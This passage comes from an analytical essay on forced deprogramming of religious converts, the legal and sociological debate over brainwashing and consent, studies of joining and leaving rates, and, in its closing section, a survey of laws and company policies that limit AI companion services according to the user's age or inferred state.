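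The longest known confinement took place in Japan. In September 1995, relatives of Toru Goto, a Unification Church member in his early thirties, shut him in an apartment. They held him for more than twelve years, moving him to other apartments, while deprogrammers visited to argue with him. His relatives put him out on the street in February 2008, severely underweight and still a believer. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone. Goto sued, and in 2014 the Tokyo High Court ordered his relatives to pay him about 22 million yen, with two deprogrammers liable for part of it. Japan's Supreme Court let the award stand in 2015.

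## How was it argued that converts could not choose?

The judges in *Katz* and the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the captives without deciding whether a religious group had taken away anyone's power to choose. Richard Delgado, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the most careful argument that groups could do this. He first set it out in *Religious Totalism* (1977) and was still defending it in 1984. Dick Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy* (1980–81), rejected it but called it the most sophisticated legal argument yet for forced deprogramming.

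### Knowledge and capacity

Delgado began with a rule that applies in most areas of law: consent is valid only if people know what they are agreeing to and are able to judge it. In *Religious Totalism as Slavery* (1980–81) he argued that recruitment into a cult keeps knowledge and capacity "in inverse proportion":

1. At first contact the recruit can judge normally but does not know who the recruiters are. They describe the event as a gathering of friends.
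2. Over the following weeks or months, isolation, lack of sleep, poor food, chanting and guilt weaken the recruit's judgment.
3. The group then reveals what it is and what it will demand.
4. The recruit agrees to stay, but has never had full knowledge and full capacity at the same time.

Similarly, a surgeon might get a patient's signature by explaining an operation only after the sedative had taken effect. The signature would be worthless because the patient never had the facts and a clear mind at the same time.

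This is a much better argument than Patrick's talk of brain waves. It does not depend on calling the converts mad or their doctrines false, and it explains why someone might stay after learning the truth. An investigator could also check its claims about when the recruiters revealed their identity and what condition the recruit was in by then.

Delgado needed the argument because of how American law treats religion. He explained the problem at a debate at New York University's law school, printed as *Panel Discussion* (1980–81). People may believe anything they like, but the state may restrict religious conduct that does enough harm, as judges had done with snake-handling. Judges hesitate, however, to call something a harm if the person gladly accepts it. Sixteen hours a day of unpaid work could be a sacrifice or an injury, and it is easier to call it an injury if the worker never validly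 consented.

Delgado also tried to avoid the question of consent. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery even if the slave once agreed to it, so he proposed treating the most controlling groups as slaveholders. He gave four reasons for the state to step in: slavery degrades the person, makes slaves miserable, corrupts the master and causes society to stagnate. He thought degradation was the strongest reason. As an example of a corrupted master, he pointed to Jim Jones, whose command over his followers ended in more than 900 deaths at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978.

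Delgado proposed remedies that became more severe as a recruit's involvement deepened. Early on, the state could make recruiters identify themselves or require a cooling-off period away from the group. If the group already dominated someone, a judge could appoint a guardian and order the person's removal. Delgado held that the state must always use the least burdensome remedy that would work. But Anthony reports that Delgado also argued for hearings without the convert present, at which a judge could order thirty days of confinement for deprogramming. Delgado's own complaint that converts never got to decide with the facts in front of them is a reason to be uneasy about such hearings.

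### Consent or capacity?

In *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law* (1980–81), the Yale sociologist Thomas Robbins found a weak point in the argument that converts could be confined because they had been deceived. He agreed that some groups deceived recruits. But deception can help explain only why people join. It cannot explain why they stay for years after learning the truth, so Delgado had to rely on fatigue and conditioning to explain that. His case therefore depended on converts' incapacity, even when he presented it as a case about consent.

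The difference matters because American states already had procedures for confining mentally incompetent people, with hearings and standards of evidence. Robbins thought the phrase "mind control" let people suggest that a convert was incompetent without having to prove it. If they argued only that the convert had not consented, they faced another difficulty, because deprogramming by force also lacks consent. Someone who has been tricked into one relationship has a complaint against the person who tricked them, but that doesn't justify forcing them into another.

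Delgado had a good answer to the common objection that his theory would let the state pick on unpopular faiths. An audience member at the *Panel Discussion* asked whether he would support deprogramming an Episcopalian. He replied that if Episcopalians hid their name, lured lonely people to a remote place, and harassed them there while denying them privacy and enough sleep, he would consider drawing the line there too. He gave a similar reply to Jeremiah Gutman, a civil liberties lawyer who had represented a Unification Church member in a suit against deprogrammers, in an answer printed with Gutman's *Extemporaneous Remarks* (1980–81): "It is the behavior of the group, not its label, that matters."

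That deals with religious favouritism, at least in principle. But a judge still cannot tell from it what condition a particular member is in, since people react differently to the same treatment. In *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free* (1984), Delgado defended the deprogramming of members who could not understand or overcome the deception and coercion that had led them to commit themselves. He thought deprogramming need not affect religious belief, yet Sylvia Buford's five stages of deprogramming end with the convert thinking as an opponent of the group.

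Delgado was in a minority. According to *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, only a few academics saw deprogramming as appropriate or as a necessary evil, and most sociologists were critical. Anthony also attacked Delgado's evidence, which included books by journalists, magazine exposés, often unsworn testimony to a Vermont senate committee, and an article by a doctor whose son was a Hare Krishna member whom deprogrammers had kidnapped twice. Delgado used these sources to claim that informed scholars agreed about which groups brainwashed people. Scholars did not agree, though none of this shows that the sources were wrong.

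### From prison camps to people who could leave

The American journalist Edward Hunter, who published a book about Communist China in 1951, brought the word "brainwashing" to the West. The psychologist Margaret Singer recounts in *The process of brainwashing* that Hunter interviewed people crossing into Hong Kong and learned from his translator that a colloquial Chinese term for ridding people of old beliefs literally meant "wash brain." The psychiatrist Robert Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein later produced more careful accounts of how captors changed prisoners' minds.

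Their subjects could not leave, and Robbins argued that this physical captivity gave the captors an unusual opportunity to persuade, one that religious groups generally lacked. He cited Alan Scheflin and Edward Opton's conclusion that true brainwashing requires prison walls and guards. Anyone applying the theory to a convert selling flowers on a street corner therefore needed something other than captivity to explain the convert's behavior. Deception could explain why the convert came, and exhaustion, guilt and fear could explain why the convert stayed.

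Delgado described some physical barriers, such as locked gates, barbed wire and camps on islands. But he thought that members who later worked outside were still captive, because the group had removed their desire to escape. He cited *United States v. Bibbs* (1977), in which labourers on Florida farms had not run away when they could. The judges still upheld convictions for holding the labourers in slavery, because the defendants had threatened them with extreme punishment if they left.

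*Bibbs* shows that people may not be free to leave even when nothing physically stops them. But the labourers feared particular men who had made particular threats, and an investigator could establish both. Delgado's convert does not want to leave and reports no threat, except perhaps damnation. Delgado acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect and that no court had yet considered whether supernatural fears could be a means of enslavement. The principle would also have helped Susan Peterson, whose captors were deprogrammers. The Minnesota judges held her unused chances to escape against her.

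Schein's model did not support the conclusion that converts had lost their free will. He wanted a neutral account of strong persuasion, so he applied it to fraternities, respectable religious orders, mental hospitals and the army as well as prison camps. If a group fits this model, its methods resemble an army's, and most people think soldiers can still make decisions. Other scholars used much stricter definitions, under which practically no group that people join voluntarily could brainwash anyone. Whether a given group practised brainwashing therefore depended partly on which expert a lawyer quoted.

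### Robbins's five criticisms

In 1984 Robbins made a broader criticism of how the groups' opponents interpreted what they saw. He thought they viewed religious groups as a hostile outsider would, but viewed deprogramming as its practitioners did. They called affection towards newcomers "love bombing," a technique for trapping them. Deprogrammed people praised the warm, family-like atmosphere of the centres where they went to recover, but nobody called that love bombing. Singer described deprogramming as little more than an intense period of giving people information, which left out the guards that an outside observer would have noticed.

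Paul Traub, a lawyer for deprogrammers, unintentionally showed how much depends on the description. He said in the *Panel Discussion* that he preferred to call his clients "religious counselors" or "agnostic missionaries" because their work would then have the same constitutional protection as the groups' work. He had tried this argument on a federal judge, who did not want to hear it.

Robbins also objected that critics of the groups accepted what angry former members said but dismissed what current members said as a product of mind control. Delgado, for example, acknowledged that members would say they were happy, but openly held that it was sounder to trust outsiders and former members than a "happy slave." He also recognized that a defender of the groups could dismiss former members as malcontents or as brainwashed by their deprogrammers.

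Critics also disputed the meaning of "coercion." Normally, coercion means giving someone an order backed by a threat, and the person knows it is happening. Flattery and selective information are manipulation, which can be wrong without overriding anyone's will. The 1981 New York bill that Governor Carey vetoed would have erased this distinction by allowing a court to infer "coercive persuasion" from repetitive chanting, repetitive tasks, or peer pressure that caused guilt. A court might have inferred it from life in a strict convent. Robbins thought the broad use of the word also led people to associate the horror of prison camps with groups that had no prisons.

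Delgado had argued that cults, unlike monasteries, concentrated on weak, depressed or psychologically vulnerable people. Robbins did not dispute that many groups recruited the lonely and unattached, but he denied that this was evidence of coercion. He reasoned that students and drifters have spare time and no mortgage or children, so they give up less by joining a commune. A recruiter who could override people's will would not need to seek them out. Robbins would have found it far more suspicious if the groups had recruited many contented middle-aged executives with large families.

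This is a good argument against treating loneliness as proof of incapacity, but it does not show that recruiters treated lonely people fairly. Someone may be able to choose and still accept bad terms because nobody else has offered companionship. Robbins also noticed that "vulnerable" already contains a judgment, because people don't call anyone vulnerable to something good, such as a promotion.

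Robbins's last criticism was that people exaggerated the deception, on which Delgado's argument relies heavily. He had spent time with several groups. Hare Krishna members sometimes wore wigs and business suits to raise money at airports, but he thought nobody could join without noticing that it was an unusual, strict religious community. Members of the Church of Bible Understanding wore large buttons reading "Get Smart Get Saved," and a visitor could soon see that they lived in squalor and handed over their wages. At a Unification Church workshop in 1974, the organisers said little about Reverend Moon, but they lectured about God from the first day.

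These visits are limited evidence, because Robbins was a sociologist who already knew who Moon was, and an unhappy nineteen-year-old might have noticed less. He also said in the *Panel Discussion* that he had seen very deceptive Unification Church workshops at Yale, and that the church's west coast branch was especially bad. He objected that critics treated the worst practices of one church as typical of hundreds of groups. David Molko and Tracy Leal, the former members who sued that church in California, fit Delgado's description closely, but their experience doesn't establish how common such cases were.

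Even these two learned the truth within about three weeks, and Robbins had never heard anyone estimate that the deception lasted longer. Delgado's argument requires recruits to lose the capacity to decide within that time. Robbins accepted that torture might break a person so quickly, but the groups did not use torture. A tired person surrounded by friendly strangers may well choose badly, but is still far from unable to choose.

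Robert Shapiro, a legal writer, had made a related objection in 1978. Experts inferred incapacity from converts' indifference to careers and public affairs, their habit of dividing the world into good and evil, and their refusal to doubt. Shapiro pointed out that these are signs of intense faith. He argued that when believers put faith above reason, the strength of their commitment should not count as evidence that they are incompetent. He would have allowed intervention if somebody proved that specific coercive techniques had deprived a person of their own mind.

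The supposed symptoms could be very weak evidence. Robbins cites a list, compiled by two sociologists, of ten signs that people took as proof that a member of the Unification Church was under mental control. The signs included a fixed smile, a glassy stare, a monotonous voice, body odour and cheap, ill-fitting clothes. Ordinary students can show several of these during examinations.

Robbins admitted that defenders of the groups made the same mistakes in reverse. They viewed deprogramming from outside and the groups from inside, took contented members at their word, and blamed former members' complaints on the influence of deprogrammers. He concluded that the debate would never be settled, because each side had chosen definitions and witnesses that guaranteed its answer. This seems too pessimistic, since researchers can count how many people join and leave, and can find former members who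 never met a deprogrammer. But such evidence can only help if people say in advance what would change their minds.

### Why a convert's denial could not count

Gutman imagined asking a member whether she was miserable in her group. If she said yes, she would presumably want to leave, and no one would need to force her. If she said no, her rescuers would reply: "You only think you are happy." Many people who believed in brainwashing reasoned like this, and they could explain every other outcome as well:

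- A member who says she is trapped confirms the theory.
- A member who says she joined freely also confirms it, because a brainwashed person would say that.
- A member who leaves without help was not vulnerable enough for the techniques to work.
- A member who goes through deprogramming and still wants to return needs more deprogramming.

Only the first of these answers is taken at face value, and simple arithmetic shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that 90 in every 100 brainwashed members would say they had joined freely and 10 would say they were trapped, and that the proportions were the same among other members. Neither statement would then help to tell the two groups apart. If one of two possible answers makes a theory more likely, the other must make it less likely. An investigator therefore cannot count both as confirmation, or throw out the denials while keeping the admissions.

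A former member who claims to have been brainwashed may add details that others can check, such as a locked gate or a confiscated passport. Those details are evidence even if the claim alone is not.

Some opponents of the groups did not apply the circular reasoning consistently. Marcia Rudin, who had co-written a book critical of the groups, said in the *Panel Discussion* that some members could not leave without deprogramming. A Unification Church member in the audience asked, "Are you saying that right now I want to leave" but am "too stupid?" Rudin said no, and that this member might be very happy. She did not explain how a deprogrammer would recognise such a person before confining them.

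The theory could still be true of some people. People who are thoroughly dominated by someone else may sincerely deny it, so investigators need evidence other than whether the person agrees with them. Robbins suggested at the same debate that incoherence might count as a loss of the ability to think, but that talking in dogma and clichés should not. The Mental Capacity Act's four abilities offer a more precise test. A member who can describe what critics say about the group, and what she would give up by staying, has shown that she understands the decision, whatever she decides.

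### Does later gratitude justify the act?

Rudin also said in the *Panel Discussion* that most deprogrammed people said they were thankful and could not have left on their own. Delgado relied on similar testimony from former members, who remembered their time in the groups as torment. Such testimony naturally carries weight, because if the person who lost their liberty is later thankful for it, it is hard to see who else is entitled to complain.

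The thanks deprogrammers received is weak evidence in their favor because of how they obtained it. As Shupe and colleagues describe conservatorships, guardians could hold converts until the group's influence was gone, which in practice meant until they recanted. Recanting was both the way to get released and the proof of recovery. William Eilers and Jason Scott pretended to recant and then escaped. Others no doubt meant it, but Delgado's argument is that pressure can produce sincere beliefs, so their sincerity does not settle whether the deprogramming was justified. Many converts were also sincerely grateful to the groups, so if gratitude excuses deprogrammers, it should excuse recruiters too.

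Delgado could answer that the two kinds of gratitude are different because a former member has both knowledge and capacity, whereas a convert never had both. This is his best defence, but it assumes that deprogramming restored the person's capacity. Some deprogrammers relied on isolation and exhaustion, which Delgado himself said make consent invalid. By his own standard, what people said at the end of such treatment should not count as free agreement. He acknowledged in a footnote that opponents of deprogramming could turn the slavery argument against it.

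Thankful people are also easier to find at anti-cult meetings than people who went back to their groups. Robbins criticised a survey of former members' psychological symptoms for leaving out those who had returned. A collection of thank-you letters would also have missed a friend he described at the *Panel Discussion*. She followed the Indian guru Meher Baba, whom he considered relatively uncontroversial. Her parents hired Patrick, and she was seized in New York and taken to the west coast. By the time she got away, she had lost her job.

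Gratitude that lasts for years, away from the deprogrammers, is better evidence that deprogramming did some good. But it cannot show that the original choice was involuntary, and neither can the later regret that Arneson discussed.

Delgado's more promising idea was to ask for permission beforehand. People could file a document naming groups they did not want to join and asking to be rescued if they ever did. He compared it to a living will, in which patients refuse certain treatments in advance. People would make the request when nobody doubted their capacity, and to cancel it they would have to appear before a judge, who could ask about outside pressure.

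This would at least base the rescue on the person's own decision. But someone who signs at nineteen may know a group only from newspaper stories, and may then think carefully before joining it at twenty-five. A judge would still have to decide whether the later choice was a symptom or a change of mind.

### Wrongs that do not depend on incapacity

Much of the case against the groups does not depend on a theory of brainwashing. Lying to recruits about who you are is wrong even if they can still think clearly, and so is exploiting people who work for you. At the New York debate, Rudin wanted officials to apply solicitation, tax, minimum-wage and consumer-protection laws to the groups. Robbins also wanted the authorities to investigate fraud and exploitation, and did not think religious freedom should exempt a group's businesses from ordinary regulation. Gutman said that both deprogrammers and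 recruiters who trapped people on islands should be prosecuted for kidnapping.

Exploitation is the harder of the two to deal with. Robbins conceded that if a member says she gladly works for almost nothing, it may be difficult to object without appealing to mind control. He suggested asking whether anybody had told her about the minimum wage or offered to pay it. An inspector can answer those questions without judging her state of mind.

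Deception is easier to address, because the state can require recruiters to tell the truth without deciding anything about the people they approach. Delgado pointed to a 1976 order by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, against Encyclopaedia Britannica, whose sales staff had been pretending to conduct surveys or give books away. The order required them to begin each visit by handing over a small card with their name, the company's name and a statement that they had come to sell encyclopedias. If the Unification Church had given Tracy Leal a similar card, she would have known on the first day who her hosts were.

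## What did studies of converts find?

Researchers can count how many people join a group and how many leave without agreeing on what brainwashing is. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, did this for the Unification Church in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). A member had asked whether she would like to study the church. Barker recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that she took about two years to get the terms she wanted, which included independent funding and a list of all the British members from which to choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, records that she also collected questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

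### Who joined and who stayed

Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Any brainwashing supposedly happened at these workshops. Fewer than 10% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Most of those who joined and then left did so voluntarily.

In 1980 the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter published a similar study of 104 potential recruits in the United States. Fewer than 9 per cent (at most nine people) joined for more than a week, and fewer than 6 per cent (at most six people) stayed for more than a year.

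The American Psychological Association relied on both studies in a brief supporting the church's side in *Molko*, the California case brought by two former members. Its lawyers argued that psychologists cannot observe free will but can observe how far a situation narrows what most people do. Most people walk past a healthy beggar who asks for money, but hand it over to a mugger who holds a knife to their throat. By this measure, the workshops were much closer to begging than to mugging. Margaret Singer, the former members' main expert, had already conceded in another case that such figures were generally valid.

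Barker's figures rule out the strongest claims about brainwashing, that the church's methods were irresistible and their effects irreversible, because nine guests in ten resisted and most of those who joined soon left. But an average can hide a small group of people who react very differently. The figures could be exactly the same if a workshop overwhelmed the judgment of three guests in a hundred and bored the rest.

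The association's lawyers accepted that if Singer could identify a type of person who typically joined, a scientist might in some circumstances call the workshops coercive for that type, but she had not tried to identify one. Barker had compared joiners with people who did not join, and found that the people she might have expected to be easiest to persuade had not joined.

Critics of the church thought 4 per cent was remarkably high. They said that only about 1 per cent of the audience at one of Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward, and that those people then went home to their families and jobs. The comparison is rough, because workshop guests had already given up a weekend to hear from the church. It does suggest that the workshops were good at recruiting, but not that the guests were unable to refuse.

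Barker's figures may also understate what happened in California. Galanter's conversations with members suggested that the church had recruited about half its new American members by deception in the early 1970s, and that recruiters in the San Francisco area generally concealed what they were doing. Langone (2005), a psychologist at an organisation critical of cults, wrote that the church's camp at Booneville in California fitted the brainwashing model far better than any other group.

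In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop at a Californian camp under an assumed identity. She expected to see brainwashing techniques and found none, but she was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her. One visit is weak evidence, though it suggests that a person can feel strong pressure and still be able to observe it.

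### Were members mentally competent?

Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, interviewed and tested 50 members and former members of various groups. Some were members who feared deprogramming, some had returned to their group after it, and the rest had left, either through deprogramming or without it. The researchers reported no evidence of insanity or mental illness in the legal sense, and nothing in the tests to suggest that any of the 50 were even "limited in their ability to make sound judgments" about their persons and property.

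This is useful evidence against treating converts as generally incompetent, as conservatorships did. But all 50 had contacted the researchers themselves about deprogramming. A member who feared being seized had good reason to seek proof of sanity, and someone in a very bad state might never have got in touch. The tests measured intelligence, personality and general mental condition, so someone could pass them and still lack the capacity to make a particular decision, such as whether to leave.

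Other psychologists used tests to compare converts with the general population. Barker's (1986) research review, *Religious Movements*, reported that the results gave little support to the idea that the people who joined were unusually weak or pathetic. Some clinical psychologists strongly disputed the results because they believed that membership produced a recognisable illness of its own.

### Did former members say they had been brainwashed?

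Barker's review cites several studies, including one by Trudy Solomon in 1981, which found that former members who left of their own accord condemned their groups much less than deprogrammed people did. Solomon studied former members of the Unification Church and observed that most of the horror stories about cults came from people who had been deprogrammed.

In 1984, the sociologist Stuart Wright published a study of 45 people who had left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God without deprogramming. He found them through posters and newspaper advertisements, interviewed them at length and asked them to choose the description that best fitted how they felt. About 30 people (67 per cent) chose "wiser for the experience," about four (9 per cent) chose "duped/brainwashed" and about three (7 per cent) chose "angry."

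Wright concluded that 91 per cent considered their participation entirely voluntary. His question does not fully support that conclusion, because people could choose only one answer. Somebody who felt both angry and duped had to leave one out, and Wright acknowledged that some of those who felt wiser also thought joining had been a mistake. He later compared the 45 leavers with 45 current members. *Book Review* (1991), in the *Cultic Studies Journal*, quotes his conclusion that accusations of brainwashing were almost completely absent.

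James Lewis, another researcher, suggested in 1986 that deprogrammed people learned to describe their past as mind control during the deprogramming. This is plausible, since recanting was usually the way to get released. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, adds that the account suited nearly everyone. It relieved former members and their parents of blame for the decision to join, and blamed only the group, which usually had little political influence.

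But the people in the two groups probably differed before any deprogrammer arrived. Parents were more likely to pay for an abduction if their child seemed deeply committed or the group seemed especially harmful. Someone who already had doubts might have left before that happened. If so, deprogrammed people might have given more negative accounts because they had worse experiences in the group. Ungerleider and Wellisch found that their four groups differed significantly in how long people had been members and in the state of their parents' marriages.

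Researchers could not ethically assign converts at random to be kidnapped, so to separate the two explanations they would need to compare what the same people said before and after deprogramming. That comparison would help only if members could speak freely beforehand, which critics of the groups denied. Barker also noted that people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time, and that few studies of any kind had used control groups.

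### The evidence of harm

People who left on their own could still be distressed for months. The British sociologist James Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, most of whom had not been deprogrammed. Many described confusion, shame, guilt and listlessness that often lasted six months or longer. Some slept for more than twelve hours a night at first, and nearly all had recurrent nightmares or other disturbing experiences. They had left because of exhaustion, poor food, constant fundraising, harsh leaders and fear. Deprogramming cannot explain most of this distress, and sociologists who dismissed the critics' complaints as stories learned from deprogrammers were wrong. But most of these former members had also been able to leave without deprogramming.

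Singer had more clinical experience with former members than most of her opponents did. By 1979 she had interviewed nearly 300 current and former members. She noticed strong similarities in what they told her about recruitment and indoctrination, and some said that guilt and fear of retaliation had made them powerless to leave when they wanted to. Their accounts deserve attention because most of the argument about brainwashing concerns people who said they wanted to stay. However, most of her therapy clients had come to her after deprogramming, and clinicians rarely meet people who left and felt fine.

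Some of the harm was beyond dispute. Singer described a couple in West Virginia whose leader ordered them to make their 23-month-old son apologise for hitting or pushing the leader's grandchild. The father beat him with a board for more than two and a half hours, and the boy died. She also described Ron Luff, a former navy petty officer who helped his leader kill an Ohio family of five. The court that sentenced Luff to 170 years in prison evidently did not think his leader's influence had removed his responsibility.

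People looking for dangerous groups did not always notice even the worst ones. Barker points out that the People's Temple did not appear in the anti-cult literature before its members died at Jonestown in 1978. Afterwards that literature mentioned Jonestown constantly, and newspapers tended to lump all the new religions together. In January 1979 a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC, about several religious movements, one of which he had made up. A tenth of respondents claimed to have heard of the invented movement, and over a quarter disliked it.

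### What psychologists decided in 1987

The American Psychological Association asked Singer and five colleagues to examine the methods that cults and intensive self-improvement courses used. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) submitted a final draft of their *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*. In early 1987, before the association had ruled on the draft, its lawyers told a court in the *Molko* brief that Singer's theory was not science. The association moved to withdraw from the brief on 24 March. Its board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the report on 11 May.

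Each side has since quoted the part of this story that it prefers. The association later explained that it had withdrawn from the brief for procedural reasons and had never found it inaccurate, so the withdrawal was not an endorsement of Singer. The board rejected her report because it thought the report lacked scientific rigour and even-handedness. But the board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so psychologists who later told courts that the association had declared brainwashing a myth were overstating what it did.

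The brief also needs to be read with care, because lawyers wrote it to win a case and Barker was one of the scholars who signed it alongside the association. Her figures were good, but they didn't fully support the brief's conclusion that the church's practices were "not coercive."

### The sociologists' quarrel

By then, most sociologists of religion regarded the question of brainwashing as settled. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* (Allen, 1998) describes how Benjamin Zablocki, a Rutgers sociologist who had lived with many religious communes since the 1960s, tried to revive the idea. Zablocki wanted colleagues to treat brainwashing as a conjecture they could test, and did not claim to have proved that it happened. The sociologist David Bromley replied with the familiar evidence that few people joined such groups and many left.

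That answer partly missed Zablocki's point. He thought brainwashing might explain why some committed members found it so hard to leave, and he was much less interested in why people joined. On that view, researchers should study the few who stayed for years, and Barker's finding that nine in ten people went home after a workshop is almost no evidence about them. High turnover is still a problem for the theory, because whatever held these members did not hold most of the people who joined with them.

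Zablocki also accused some of his opponents of taking money from the groups they studied without disclosing it. Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (2019), repeat the complaint and add that scholars on both sides had earned fees as expert witnesses, which can push people towards more extreme claims. Barker had defended academics who attended conferences paid for by the Unification Church, although a British research council funded her own study of it. These ties are a reason to check a scholar's data carefully. Singer's concession about the joining rates is valuable because she had a strong incentive to dispute them.

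Stephen Kent, a Canadian sociologist, uses "brainwashing" to mean an organisational programme that includes harsh punishment, forced confession, isolation, hard labour and intense study of doctrine. An investigator can find out whether a group does these things. By Kent's definition, a group could brainwash people who remained able to choose. Kent and Lindquist concede that scholars have often failed to make clear whether the word means such a programme or the mental condition it is supposed to produce.

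This ambiguity helps explain why the two sides talked past each other for so long. Langone complained that sociologists had attacked an extreme theory, in which converts became robots, while most clinicians held a more moderate one. His complaint had some merit. Ted Patrick had believed something close to the robot theory, but Singer wrote of pressures that "constrict attention, limit personal relationships, and devalue reasoning." The moderate theory is much easier to believe. It is a good reason to warn people and to help those who want to leave, but a poor reason to lock anybody up, because someone whose attention is constricted may still be able to decide.

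### Did most people leave without deprogramming?

Opponents of deprogramming often said that far more members left on their own than through deprogramming. Surveys of former members gave conflicting results. Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague surveyed 426 people from 48 groups, and about 70 per cent had been deprogrammed. Langone later surveyed about 300 people from 101 groups. Only 13 per cent had been deprogrammed, while 60 per cent had left without any intervention and 9 per cent had been expelled. Both surveys found people through personal contacts, so neither can show how most members left. The first drew heavily on parents' organisations, which were in touch with deprogrammers, so it was bound to find many deprogrammed people.

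Barker's study is much better evidence because she began with people entering the church and followed them. Her estimates of the church's size support the same conclusion. She thought it had never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more might have passed through during the 1970s. If so, at least 20,000 left. Langone and Bromley, who disagreed about much else, both found that about 60 per cent of deprogrammings ended with the person leaving. At that rate, deprogrammers would have needed to seize nearly 17,000 members of the church to account for half the departures. Patrick claimed only about 2,000 clients by 1980, from all kinds of groups.

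The claim is therefore almost certainly right for the Unification Church, even if Barker's estimates are far off. There is little evidence about hundreds of smaller groups. Some of the departures described as "unaided" may also have involved a lot of persuasion from a worried relative or an old friend.

Barker also concluded that converts whose parents had them kidnapped would probably have left anyway. This is reasonable for someone who joined last month, but less so for a member of ten years, because the people most likely to leave have already gone. Her conclusion also makes the 60 per cent success rate hard to interpret, because some of the people counted as successes would have left within a year or two without a deprogrammer, and nobody can say how many. The other 40 per cent went back, and Barker found that people who did so were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted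 their parents.

None of these studies tested whether long-standing members had the capacity to decide whether to leave, and some of those members may have lacked it. But a judge could not have inferred incapacity from membership, because most people who met the same recruiters did not join, and most of those who did eventually left.

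## Which limits on AI depend on a judgment about the user?

Barbara Underwood's parents had to persuade a judge before they could take control of her. When an adult runs into a limit on an AI assistant, software usually applies it without any person being involved. The reason for the limit may be a law, a company policy or a guess about who the user is.

Some limits on AI depend on the user's age, a state of mind that software infers from the conversation, or a finding by a doctor or a court. Others apply regardless of the user. A limit may restrict access to a service, the content of its replies or the design of the product. It also matters who decides, and whether users find out and can challenge the decision.

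The table below covers five governments and two companies. China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. New York has a law on AI companions that already covers users of all ages, and a second, to protect minors, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Australia's parliament passed an online safety law in November 2026. Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, and since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have added their own rules.

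| Rule | Trigger | What it limits or requires | Who decides | Is the user told, and can they appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: dependence reminder | Inferred state | Design: a notice that AI wrote the replies | Provider | The user sees the notice and can complain to the provider |
| China: emergency intervention | Inferred state: danger to life or serious financial loss | Provider steps in and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider | No duty to tell the user first; complaint to the provider |
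| China: older users | Age | Guidance, warnings and help; no feature withheld | Provider | The user sees the warnings and can complain to the provider |
| New York: law on minors | Age not yet established | Content and design: twelve kinds of feature | Operator, by methods the state permits | Operator must offer more than one age check; no appeal procedure in the Act |
| New York: earlier law | Nothing for reminders; signs of suicidal thoughts for referrals | Design: reminders and crisis referrals | Operator | The user sees both |
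| Australia: emotional intimacy amendment | Age (children) | Content and design | Provider, under a regulator | No decision about an individual adult |
| Illinois: AI therapy | Nothing about the user | Access to therapy without a licensed professional | Legislature; a state agency enforces | Public rule; no individual decision to appeal |
| EU: Article 5(1)(b) | Vulnerability of the people affected | Design and use: exploitation | Regulators and courts | The ban binds companies, not the vulnerable person |
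| OpenAI: age prediction | Inferred age | Content | OpenAI's software | An adult can reverse it by proving their age |
| OpenAI: switching models | Inferred distress | Which model answers | OpenAI's software | ChatGPT names the model if asked; OpenAI announced no appeal |
| Anthropic: adults only | Signs that the user is under 18 | Access to the account | Software, then a review | The user can appeal |

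None of these rules requires a medical or legal finding that the user lacks capacity. Under most of them, a company makes the first and often the only decision.

### What China dropped from its draft

China's measures cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists exemptions, including customer service, work assistants and tools that answer factual questions, provided they do not offer such interaction.

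China's internet regulator had published a much more demanding draft in December 2025. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, providers would have had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene if a user showed extreme emotion or addiction. If a user proposed suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation. The draft would also have banned services that simulated an older user's relatives.

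The regulator dropped the duty to assess users, the human takeover and the ban on simulated relatives from the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). It kept but softened the duty to intervene. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) attributes the changes partly to the difficulty of applying the draft to millions of users. At the same time, the regulator tightened the rules for children and banned virtual partners and relatives for anyone under 18.

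The measures keep a weaker form of the requirement to detect dependence. Providers must be able to warn about excessive dependence, and if they discover that a user is tending towards it, they must remind that user, by a pop-up or an equally conspicuous notice, that AI generated the replies. The measures do not define excessive dependence, so each provider must decide what counts.

Anyone who uses a service for more than two hours without a break gets a separate reminder to watch the time. Latham & Watkins describe this as a response to signs of dependence, but the article applies to every user. The draft would have told people to pause, whereas the final text lets a user close either message and carry on. Mill preferred this kind of warning to the use of force.

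The rule on emergencies is more intrusive. The draft would have required providers to collect emergency contacts from minors and older people. The final measures tell providers to ask users in general for their age, a guardian or emergency contact, and other necessary information. If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must offer calming words and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger, or the user has suffered or is facing a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

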